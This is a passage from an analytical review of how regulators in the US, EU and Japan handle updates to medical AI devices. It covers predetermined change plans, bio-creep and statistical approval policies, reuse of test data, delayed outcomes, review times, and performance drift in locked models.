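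One likely reason is that a plan adds work to an application when the maker is eager to start selling. FDA has to be satisfied with every change in the plan. If problems with the plan remain, FDA may authorize the device once the maker withdraws it from the application. A maker can add a plan after its device is on the market, but Baumhardt points out that it cannot use the shorter special 510(k) for this. Many makers may also see little need for a plan because they rarely retrain. González and colleagues cite a finding that updates with new data were reported for only 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices.

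It is much less clear how many of the plans cover retraining, new equipment or particular groups of patients. FDA recommends that public summaries of a device list the planned changes and the tests they must pass, though makers may leave out trade secrets. Some evidence comes from the changes FDA still reviews one at a time. Innolitics counted 12 special 510(k)s for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, for changes including new model outputs, new patient populations and new connections with other clinical systems. A plan might have covered a new connection but would rarely cover a new patient population.

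### Similar schemes in Europe and Japan

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act exempts planned changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after release, but only if the maker described the changes in the technical documentation at the first conformity assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A maker might write a single sentence about periodic retraining, or a full protocol with test sets and passing scores. A lenient reading would exempt changes that nobody had really examined. The Act calls for the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how much detail is required.

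A planned update to a medical AI system could be exempt under the AI Act and still need a notified body's approval as a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation.

The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would close this gap by adding PCCPs. As in the United States, the maker would submit the plan with its application. As of late August 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee had drafted amendments, but the Parliament and the Council still had to agree on the reform. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says they may delay the reform, revise it substantially or never adopt it. The paper also calls for guidance on how to put plans into practice and on when a change outside a plan should lead to a new assessment.

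Japan has had a similar scheme since 2020, called Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice (IDATEN). Once the regulator confirms a maker's plan of changes to an approved device, the maker can make those changes by notifying the regulator, without applying for approval again. Requiring a short notice in the American system too would add little to makers' burden and would let FDA spot a company that was updating unusually often.

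### Changes that nobody foresaw

The most common objection to these plans is that they cover only changes the maker can predict when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI often cannot predict these changes. It adds that in countries that already have plans, such as the United States, the plans' flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

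Defenders of plans can reply that unforeseen changes most need a review, since nobody has assessed their risks. This is convincing when an update gives a device a new role. FDA's skin-lesion software, for example, was meant for doctors. If the maker gives the results directly to patients, someone with a dangerous lesion might read a reassuring result and never see a doctor. The tests in the original plan would not measure that risk, because they assumed a doctor would be involved.

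But sometimes an unexpected event creates the need for an ordinary update. Suppose a new respiratory infection changes how chest X-rays look, and the feeding-tube software begins to miss misplaced tubes. Retraining might be enough to fix it, but if the plan's rules for collecting data exclude patients with the infection, the maker has to submit a new application. While the regulator reviews it, hospitals have to keep using the failing software or turn it off.

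Makers can avoid much of this problem by planning their response without trying to predict the cause. A plan could make any serious distribution shift a trigger for retraining, and require the maker to test the retrained model on recent patients. FDA already lists a drift in the data as a possible trigger, and accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. The safe breadth of a plan therefore depends on its tests. Permission to retrain whenever performance falls would allow almost any change if the test were weak, but could be justified if the plan required a demanding test on new patients.

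A planned change can still be unsafe. FDA judges it by what is known when the maker applies, but the maker may not make the change until years later, when patients and equipment have changed. If the plan lets the maker reuse an old group of test patients, as IMVARIA did, the test becomes less informative every year. Regulators could give plans an expiry date. Makers would then have to renew them periodically, which would bring back some of the delay that plans are meant to remove, but much less than reviewing every update would.

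The objection is strongest for systems that learn continually, because their makers may have no list of changes to submit. FDA has suggested limits on automatic updates, which would partly address this. For example, an alarm might adjust its threshold for each patient, but only within a fixed range. The maker could test both ends of that range in advance, and the regulator would know the most that the alarm could change. Setting such limits is much harder when learning can alter every part of a large model, because no simple range describes what the model might become. A plan for such a system would have to rely on automatic tests before each change took effect, and the regulator would mainly be approving those tests.

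## Testing whether an update is good enough

Any test will sometimes pass a bad update, and a maker that updates often will run many tests. If 20 bad updates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. A regulator that approves a maker's tests in advance therefore has to consider how the tests perform as a series. FDA's 2019 proposal for change plans did not specify which tests makers should run. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several ways of running such a series.

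### How acceptable updates add up to a worse model

In their definition, an update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than the non-inferiority margin and at least one measure improves. Write m(f) for the score of version f on some measure, and ε for the margin. A new version f′ can then replace f if

m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one.

The margin lets a maker give up a little specificity for more sensitivity, or the reverse, but small losses can accumulate. Suppose a model starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the margin is five percentage points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

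| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Update 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Update 16 | 70% | 70% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but after 16 updates the model misses 100 more of every 1,000 patients who have the disease and raises 100 more false alarms for every 1,000 who don't. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may have to be no worse than the last one rather than the first. A company might cause it unintentionally, for example by replacing an expensive input with a cheaper one and later simplifying the model to make it easier to explain.

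Comparing each version with the original would stop this decline at update 2, when both measures are already below 80%.

### Showing that an update is no worse

China's rule for data-driven changes gives developers an incentive to run small tests, as does any rule that allows an update unless the data show harm. A non-inferiority test is stricter because the data must show that any loss is within the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules for an update that lowers a score by 20 points, with a margin of five points and a test so small that its standard error is ten points. The update passes the first rule about 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

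The gap can widen when a regulator wants to protect many groups of patients. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update tested on 32 groups, with 512 cases in each. In one group the true loss was 2.2 points, just over the limit of two. The first rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the second. With only one group, the first rule released it in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with 32 groups because the researchers applied the usual correction for making many comparisons, which makes harm in any single group harder to detect. The second rule needs no such correction, because the update has to pass in every group.

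The excess loss in this simulation was tiny, so the 99.7% does not mean that the first rule would miss a large one. The stricter rule also needs a lot of data. In a test on real images of handwritten digits, no new version passed, not even one with better average accuracy. A maker with few patients in some groups might never have an update that qualifies.

### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon compared six policies, which differ mainly in the earlier versions that a new one has to match.

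| Policy | What a new version must do |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing, since the maker releases every update |
| Reset | Pass a test against the version now in use |
| Baseline | Pass a test against the original version |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Pass against every version approved so far, within an error budget |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | As for BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget |
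| Fixed | The maker never updates |

Under BAC, the maker tests a new version against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad version can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of a wrong approval is no higher than for a single test, however many versions came before.

The error budget limits the number of bad approvals the maker can expect to make. Each time the maker starts testing a new version, it uses part of the budget, equal to the chance that a bad version would pass. In the simulations the budget was 0.2 for any 15 consecutive rounds, so the policy allowed on average no more than one bad approval in 75 rounds, or about six years for a maker that proposes an update every month. Reset used a 5% error rate in every round, which adds up to 0.75 over 15 rounds. BAC could use only about 1.3%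 per round if it spread the budget evenly.

The 15 rounds form a moving window. When a test drops out of the window, the maker gets back the share of the budget that test used. With an unlimited window, the maker would never get any budget back, and the tests would eventually become too strict for even good updates to pass. But a short window can let bad approvals keep occurring at a low rate for as long as the policy runs.

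BABR rewards a maker for improving its product. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if it proves strictly better than the previous one, and each new benchmark adds to the maker's budget. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward ordinary approvals because a maker could otherwise increase its budget by alternating between two nearly equal versions.

### The cost of caution

They ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the sensitivity of the final version in the first two scenarios and the average over the whole run in the third.

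| Policy | Proposals keep getting worse (final) | Proposals rise and fall (final) | Proposals steadily improve (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |

In the first scenario, each proposal was worse than the version in use by half the margin on one measure and better by a quarter of the margin on the other, as in the hand-worked example. Under Reset, sensitivity fell from about 0.788 to 0.715 over 200 rounds, so the final model missed 73 more patients per 1,000 than the original. Under BAC, it fell only to 0.778. Reset approved about nine updates per run, and BAC about one. None of the proposals was worth having, so caution did no harm and Fixed did best.

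Baseline did as well as BAC in that scenario but worse in the second, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The original model had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so under Baseline a later version could lose much of the progress and still pass. Baseline ended at 0.749, compared with 0.799 for BAC. Reset ended slightly higher, at 0.801, because its looser tests let improvements through sooner. Feng and colleagues consider this scenario more realistic than the first, since few makers would propose only bad updates. These results suggest that comparing each version with the last one is dangerous mainly when small losses keep recurring.

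The third scenario shows how much caution can delay the benefit of good updates. The maker retrained the same model on a growing set of patients for 40 rounds. Per 1,000 patients with the disease, BAC missed on average 97 more than Blind, but 251 fewer than Fixed. BAC lost ground to Blind while waiting for improvements to be approved, but it had almost caught up by the end, with a final sensitivity of 0.952 against 0.958, because the maker eventually proposed a version so much better that the tests easily detected the difference. Most of the average gap came from testing at all, since even Reset averaged a sensitivity of only 0.840. BAC's average was just 0.015 lower than Reset's, although it gives much stronger protection.

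BABR's rewards made almost no difference. Even when every proposal was four points better on both measures, BABR's average sensitivity was 0.757, compared with 0.753 for BAC.

These simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. In a final set, the accuracy of each version rose and fell over time. When all versions rose and fell together, BAC did as well as Fixed. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC did worse than Fixed, which made no updates, because past results no longer predicted which version would do better next. A proposal that was worse on average could look better for a while and win approval. Averaged over the run, sensitivity was 0.687 for BAC and 0.712 for Fixed. The final scores, 0.633 for BAC and 0.773 for Fixed, exaggerate the difference because the last round came when the original version was doing unusually well.

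Feng, Emerson and Simon doubted that any fully automatic policy could both limit errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggested that experts fully review the system every couple of years, with automatic tests in between.

### Learning how readily to approve

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) developed a method called learning to approve for patient populations that change over time. It lets the software abstain from making a prediction, in which case a doctor takes over or orders more tests. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, δ, on the same scale as the loss from a wrong prediction. If δ is 0.1, a version with an average loss of 0.15 is worse than always abstaining.

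The method also learns from experience how cautious to be. It runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from always abstaining to releasing the newest version at once, and gives each strategy a weight. When the outcomes for a round come in, it updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ × loss),

and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. The learning rate λ averaged 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that rate, if one strategy's loss is 0.1 higher than another's in every round, its weight relative to the other falls by about 15% per round, or 80% after ten rounds.

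Feng proved that the expected average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is an allowance fixed in advance. The proof holds for any sequence of proposed updates, however bad, because the method can always abstain. But it assumes a limit on how far any version's loss can move from its recent average, so a sudden epidemic could break the guarantee. The guarantee is also fairly loose, since ε was 60% of δ in the simulations, so the average loss could in theory reach 1.6 times the loss from switching the software off.

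The method did much better than that in Feng's simulations of four settings. In one setting, the patients changed each time a standard statistical test approved a new version. The test did badly there, though it did well when patients were stable. A version of the method with 12 strategies matched or beat each of the four individual strategies in all four settings. It abstained more often when approvals kept going wrong and less often when patients were stable and the updates were good.

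Feng then tested the learning-to-approve method on records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2009 and 2019. A simulated maker retrained a model every quarter to predict which patients would die in hospital. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Releasing every update without a test gave an average loss of 0.075, slightly better than the roughly 0.08 from learning to approve. However, patients' dates in the hospital's database had been shifted at random within a year to protect their privacy, which probably hid some of the real changes.

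A second experiment used exact dates but was outside medicine. Its model predicted how many stars Yelp reviewers had given a business. Without updates, the model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars in about ten years. In this experiment, repeated statistical tests worked best, and learning to approve did almost as well.

A hospital would find parts of this method hard to accept. The software abstains at random rather than on the patients it is least sure about. The burden of each abstention is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a doctor who can handle five extra cases a day may not manage 50. And the method tracks a single measure of loss, so it could allow more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms unless the regulator specified how much each kind of error counts.

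### Reusing the same test patients

BAC's guarantee depends on testing with newly collected data. Makers often reuse one set of test patients instead, as IMVARIA did, and a model can become tuned to that set. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a system passes the test every time because it gives the right answer on every stored test case, but gives the wrong answer on everything else.

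One defense is to tell the developer less about the results. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a group that included four FDA researchers, studied tests that return only a yes or a no. Even a yes or a no gives the developer information it can use to choose its next proposal. With five rounds of proposals, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 versions that the developer might submit, depending on the earlier answers. The simplest safeguard, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate among all 31. A 5% limit becomes about 0.16% for each test, which is so strict that many good updates fail.

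Feng and colleagues found two ways to make this less severe. The first is to transfer an update's share of the error rate to later tests if it passes. The second is to account for the similarity between successive versions of a model. These versions usually resemble each other and so tend to pass or fail together, which means that testing ten near-copies gives a developer far fewer chances of a lucky pass than testing ten unrelated models. In their experiments, methods that used these ideas kept wrong approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections did. But a developer whose update fails would need separate data to find out which patients it failed on.

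The more versions a maker tests, the greater the chance that at least one harmful version passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a maker that tested 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same data and could release any that passed. It released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, but in only 3.0% when the test was corrected for the number of candidates. If a maker reports only the candidate it chose, a regulator cannot tell that the result needed correcting.

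*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a way to choose and test an update when the maker has no fresh data. The maker splits its labeled patients into three parts, picks the best candidate using two of them, and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has served as the test. It accepts the update only if a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the gain is above half a point. Compared with accepting any update that improved the score, this method cut the share of accepted updates that brought no real improvement on separate data from 20% to zero across 12 clinical prediction tasks.

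That result is less certain than it looks, because eight of the 12 tasks came from two health surveys. When the analysis treated each data source as a single case, the reduction was no longer statistically clear. The candidates were also simple changes, such as new alarm thresholds or combinations of existing models. Across all five collections of data that Sunaryono used, between 38% and 64% of updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less were not improvements. For apparent gains above two points, the share was at most 4%. A maker might therefore do better to combine several small changes and test them as one larger update.

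A maker that can generate unlimited test data can have a much stronger guarantee. Sun and colleagues studied AI systems that analyze experiments, such as trials of whether a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original. For each update, a computer can simulate new trials whose right answer is known. The researchers also give each successive update a smaller share of a lifetime error budget. The share for update number r is proportional to 1/r², so the tenth update gets a hundredth of the first one's share. The shares add up to a finite total however many updates follow.

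In the two examples, systems that kept changing without validation reached false-positive rates of 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems had 82% and 96% of the best valid updates' ability to detect real effects. Makers of medical devices can seldom use this approach, because nobody can simulate a chest X-ray program's future patients as reliably as the data from a standard drug trial.

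### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

All these tests compare a model's outputs with the right answers, which may take years to get. The bio-creep study by Feng, Emerson and Simon discusses GRAIL's blood test for early cancer, which the company's study counted as correct if a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. A maker that updated such a test every month would have released 30 versions before it had complete results for the first. It could use an earlier sign of cancer instead, but would have to show that this sign predicts the diagnosis.

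Some patients' true diagnoses are never established, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and a model flags 60 of them. Doctors investigate everyone it flags and confirm those 60 cases, but find only ten of the other 40. The recorded sensitivity is 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. If a new version flagged some of the 30 undiagnosed cases, they would count as false alarms unless doctors followed them up.

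The model's advice can change the outcome too. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct alarm looks like a false one. This can bias a comparison in favor of a new version. Patients whom the old version flagged are treated and stay well, so most of the recorded sepsis cases are ones it missed. An update that flags different patients will score better on those records, even if it is no better overall. If the maker retrains the model on the same records, it may also learn to treat patients like those it helped as if they were not in danger.

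Feng's method for learning to approve does not solve these problems, because it assumes correct and prompt answers for a representative sample of patients. It also excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. A maker could get cleaner data by hiding the software's output from doctors for a random group of patients. This is easier to justify before a hospital adopts the software than after staff rely on it.

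When expert answers are slow or expensive, a maker may use a large language model to grade the outputs instead. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating these AI judges. If a maker uses a judge's scores to choose updates, a high score may mean only that the update suits the judge. The paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way. It acknowledges that the evidence is new and that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints, including the claim that judges built on different models make the same mistakes.

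### AEGIS: a set of rules in practice

The AEGIS software of Afdideh and colleagues turns a change plan into a fixed sequence of checks. For the sepsis model, the software rejects a candidate with a sensitivity below 0.65, roughly what ordinary hospital warning scores achieve. It refers a candidate to clinicians if sensitivity is only just above that floor, or more than 0.015 below the first version's. If the candidate passes both checks but between 30% and 70% of the input measurements have shifted, the software approves it with extra monitoring. Otherwise, the software approves it without extra monitoring. A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on new patients or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted.

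AEGIS approved the first five retrained models, which used ordinary data from one hospital. The sixth round added patients from a second hospital, and 41% of the measurements shifted, so the software approved that model with extra monitoring. It sent the seventh to clinicians. The eighth and ninth passed, and the tenth failed. The researchers had designed the last five rounds to trigger particular decisions. The results therefore confirm that the software follows its rules, but provide little evidence of how well those rules would catch an unexpected fault.

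The eighth decision is hard to defend. That candidate had a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than the 0.702 of the candidate that had just been sent to clinicians for review, and 0.026 below the first version's. AEGIS still approved it because an alarm for the version in use went off in the same round, which triggered an exception that the paper calls "gold-standard deferral". Otherwise, clinicians would have reviewed the candidate. But the alarm came from only 100 records with extreme, artificial values. In a real hospital, such records might point to a broken sensor, in which case a weaker model would not help.

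The result also depends on which measures have limits. AEGIS compares a candidate's sensitivity with the first version's but has no similar limit for specificity, so it approved the ninth candidate despite the many extra false alarms. Feng, Emerson and Simon's definition, with a margin of 0.05, would reverse the results. The ninth candidate would be unacceptable because it lost 0.077 in specificity, while the seventh would be acceptable because it lost only 0.021 in sensitivity and improved in specificity.

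Reusing the same test patients in every round did little harm in this experiment, because the researchers retrained on a set schedule and did not adjust the model in response to its scores. A company under pressure to get an update approved might make such adjustments. Chance can also affect close decisions. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, the seventh candidate got the same decision only 59% of the time. For test sets of fewer than about 500 patients, they recommend a non-inferiority test instead of a simple comparison of scores.

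The second experiment tested software that outlines brain tumors on MRI scans. Each version's score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, and 1 is a perfect match. A new version had to score at least 0.676 and do no worse than the last approved version. Scores on the fixed test set rose to 0.742 by the seventh round. The next five candidates scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and AEGIS rejected them all.

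A slightly looser rule would have produced bio-creep. If the maker had allowed a loss of just over 0.019 from the last approved version, the eighth candidate would have passed and become the new standard. The other four would then have passed too, because each scored close enough to the one before. In total, the score would have fallen by 0.044 but stayed above the floor.

Yet these rejected versions may have been improvements for some patients. AEGIS also scored versions on batches of newly arrived scans. All four rejected versions with such a score did better than the last approved version, and the score reached 0.931 in the 11th round, up from 0.892 in the seventh. But each batch contained different scans, so the later ones may have been easier. To find out, the maker would need to run the approved version on the same new scans. If the rejected version still scored higher, the fixed test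 set would no longer represent the patients arriving at the hospital, and the gate would be blocking a better model for them.

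## What medical AI loses by waiting

How much a delayed update harms patients depends on how long the delay lasts and how much worse the old version is than the new one. FDA records show the length of delays fairly well, but there is much less evidence on what patients lose.

### How often makers retrain

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) matched 567 authorizations in FDA's public records up to July 2023 to 416 separate AI devices. It counted an authorization as an update if the predicate was an earlier AI device of the same type from the same maker. Makers had updated 101 of the 416 devices at least once, but they reported retraining only six devices on new data.

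Most updates gave the maker something new to sell. Makers added a task to 55 devices. FractureDetect, for example, had looked for broken wrists and was extended to ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices began accepting a new kind of input, such as 3D mammograms. The makers that did retrain disclosed little about it. One mentioned 400 scans, one said it had doubled its data, one said it had added 30%, and the other three gave no amounts.

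The median time from one authorization to the next was 17 months, with a range of 3.5 months to about six years. That median covers only devices that makers updated. After allowing for devices too new to have had an update, Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of devices get some kind of update within two years, and 35% within seven. They estimated that 1.4% are retrained within two years, with the share leveling off at 1.7%.

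The records cannot show whether the approval requirement caused these low numbers. New medical images and the experts who label them cost money, and many of these companies have few customers and may not be able to afford regular retraining. A new feature also attracts buyers more easily than a slightly more accurate version of an old one. The makers of the other 95 updated devices went through review for other kinds of changes, which suggests that review mainly deters the updates with the least commercial return.

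Some retraining may also be missing from the count. The makers of 22 devices reported changing the model without specifying how. If all 22 changes had involved retraining, the total would still be only 28 of 416 devices, or about 7%. But the study could not detect retraining that a maker judged too minor for a new application and documented only in its own files.

The pattern seems to have changed little since then. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorizations by June 2026 for about 1,195 separate devices. Repeat authorizations therefore made up 26% of the list, compared with 27% in Wu and colleagues' data, although the two studies matched versions differently. Alshahrani did not count retraining. One company, Aidoc, had 35 authorizations for six product names, mostly because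 it had extended its triage software to new medical findings.

### How long a review takes

The 17 months between authorizations include the time the maker spends developing the update. The review itself takes about five months. Three studies and FDA statistics measure review time for different groups of devices. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers three decades of AI devices, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers those authorized in 2024. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives figures for the agency's radiology office, which handles about three-quarters of AI devices but also ordinary scanners. MedTech Dive (2026) reports an analysis of all devices by the investment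 bank BTIG.

| Devices | Period | Time to a 510(k) decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 AI devices | 1995–2024 | Median 134 days | Zapotoczny and colleagues |
| 159 AI devices | 2024 | Median 151 days | Almarie and colleagues |
| 461 radiology devices, with or without AI | Applications from fiscal year 2025 | Average 150 days | FDA |
| All devices | First half of 2026 | Average about 156 days | MedTech Dive |

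None of these figures separates updates from new products, and updates may be quicker. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 510(k) reviews that lasted from seven to 722 days. The median for De Novo devices authorized in 2024 was 372 days.

FDA accounts for only about half of the wait. Of the 150 days in the radiology office, FDA spent an average of 78 working on the application, and the company spent 72 answering FDA's questions. A maker with a complete application can therefore expect a faster decision. The quickest fifth of applications took 86 days or less, and the slowest fifth took 231 or more.

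FDA cleared 456 of the 461 radiology devices on which it reached a decision. The reviews could still have been useful, because companies withdrew another 18 applications and many others may have fixed problems that FDA's questions revealed. The prospect of review also discourages companies from submitting weak products. Still, FDA nearly always clears a good update eventually, so the main drawbacks of review for such an update are the delay and the work of applying.

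The radiology office's average wait grew from 135 days for applications from fiscal year 2023 to 142 days for those from 2024. FDA missed its overall goal for 510(k) decision times in fiscal year 2024. In 2025 the agency cut more than 3,000 jobs, and it now wants to hire more than 2,000 people. According to MedTech Dive, a draft agreement would lower the goal for 510(k) decisions from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032.

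European makers may have waited longer. González and colleagues cite figures from July 2023, when only seven of 35 notified bodies were offering audits within a year. This was largely because every existing product needed a new certificate under the MDR. The figures are more than three years old, and they reflect a backlog of certificates rather than the time needed to review one update.

In the United States, a manufacturer can avoid the wait for changes covered by a plan that the FDA accepted in advance. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices in their 2024 sample. That is more than the 15 Carvalho's team counted for all years through the end of 2024, so the overall share of AI devices with a plan may be closer to 4% than 3%.

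### An update that helps one hospital and harms another

A five-month delay matters only if the new version is better for the patients who would get it. Wu and colleagues tested this for software that detects collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. They used images from three American hospitals: Stanford Health Care in California, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland.

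For each hospital, they trained five copies of a standard image model that differed only in their random starting points, and averaged the five predictions. They tested this combined model on patients from the other two hospitals, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 5,000 X-rays from one of those hospitals. They then tested the updated model at the new hospital and the original one.

| Original hospital | New hospital | AUC at new hospital, before and after | AUC at original hospital, before and after |
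|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

In all six cases, AUC rose at the new hospital and fell at the original one. The average gain was 0.075 and the average drop was 0.176, and the drop was larger than the gain in five cases. The gain from Stanford to NIH was too small to be statistically clear.

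The last row shows how much performance a hospital can lose by freezing a model. In Boston, the NIH model scored only 0.645, not far above random guessing. After training on 5,000 local images, it did slightly better than the model the researchers trained in Boston from the start, which scored 0.879. This case accounts for much of the average gain, since scores at the new hospital rose by an average of only 0.044 in the other five.

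The fourth row shows the danger of an unchecked update. The Boston model improved clearly at NIH, and a maker that tested it only there would have had good reason to release it. In Boston, the same update cut AUC from 0.878 to 0.610. A test at the original hospital would have exposed the problem in all six cases, since even the smallest loss was 0.096. The maker could have run that test without a regulator, and it need not have taken five months. A gate adds protection here mainly if makers would otherwise skip the test or ignore the result.

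A careful maker would probably do better than these updates did. The researchers fine-tuned every part of the model without mixing in any of the original hospital's images, which makes catastrophic forgetting more likely. They acknowledge that other retraining methods could give different results. The hospitals also recorded their diagnoses differently, so part of the change in AUC may reflect what each one counted as a collapsed lung. And the experiment shows what happens when a model moves to another hospital, which may be a bigger change than a few years at the same one.

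Wu and colleagues recommend that regulators let each hospital keep the version that suits it. According to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a model's accuracy depends on the local scanners, imaging protocols and patients, which is another reason to let versions differ.

### How quickly locked models decline

A model can also get worse at the hospital where it has always been used, as patients and treatments change. The evidence suggests that this decline is often slow but does not always show up in AUC.

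A study from Hong Kong found little decline in performance as models aged. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of patient records from 2008 to 2017, then tested how well each one predicted deaths among intensive care patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model, and the best result, 0.881, came from 2013 data. The difference between the 2008 and 2017 models works out to about 0.003 per year. At that rate, a five-month wait would lower the AUC by about 0.001, which is too little to notice.

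*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a locked model with regularly retrained ones. The researchers trained a model on 2016 and 2017 data to predict which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023.

| Version | Average AUC, 2018–2023 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.875 | 83.0% |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 85.9% |
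| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 85.7% |

Retraining helped, but doing it twice as often brought no further gain. On average, then, a delay of a few months did little harm compared with never updating. The harm may have been greater during the COVID-19 pandemic, because most of the locked model's decline came between 2020 and 2022, and quick updates help most after a sudden change like that.

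The locked model's AUC was higher in the simulation than the 0.860 it had achieved in training, but the average daily error in its bed predictions rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUC can rise while bed predictions get worse because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Bed predictions also depend on calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model predicts an average risk of 10% across 100 patients and 20 of them need a bed, its calibration is poor, even if it ranks them perfectly.

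Smaller studies show the same pattern. *Risk prediction for 12-month post-prostatectomy urinary incontinence* tested a locked model on 465 later patients at the hospital where the researchers had developed it. The AUC was still 0.836, but the model predicted about 27 cases (an average risk of 5.9%) and 38 occurred (8.2%). *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports an AUC of 0.88 in 152 later patients, but a clear loss of calibration. Those patients closely resembled the earlier ones, so the model may have been overconfident from the start rather than out of date.

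A model can also get worse at ranking patients. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, a model predicting how uncertain cancer patients feel about their illness had an AUC of 0.763 for the patients used in training, 0.724 for other patients from the same period, and 0.663 for later patients at the same hospital. Only the drop of 0.061 between the last two groups could be due to the passage of time.

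Poor calibration is often easy to correct without retraining. For the incontinence model, the maker could add 0.445 to the log-odds of every prediction, where the log-odds of a risk p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A patient with a predicted risk of 10% would then get

ln(0.10/0.90) + 0.445 ≈ −1.75,

which corresponds to a risk of about 15%. The correction leaves the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, unchanged. But it would move more patients above any fixed alarm setting, which changes sensitivity and specificity. For an FDA-authorized device, the maker might therefore need a new 510(k) for a one-line correction. This kind of update seems well suited to a plan approved in advance.

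All of these were research models, and several of the studies were small. There is much less evidence about authorized products in daily use. González and colleagues noted in 2024 that many had not been on the market long enough to show a serious decline. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself, and note that few hospitals have published such experience. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often relies on informal user feedback and occasional audits, which can miss problems. In research on antibiotic resistance, *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* found only one study that had tracked a model's performance prospectively, and that study found a decline. The scarcity of reported declines is therefore weak evidence that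 products are stable.

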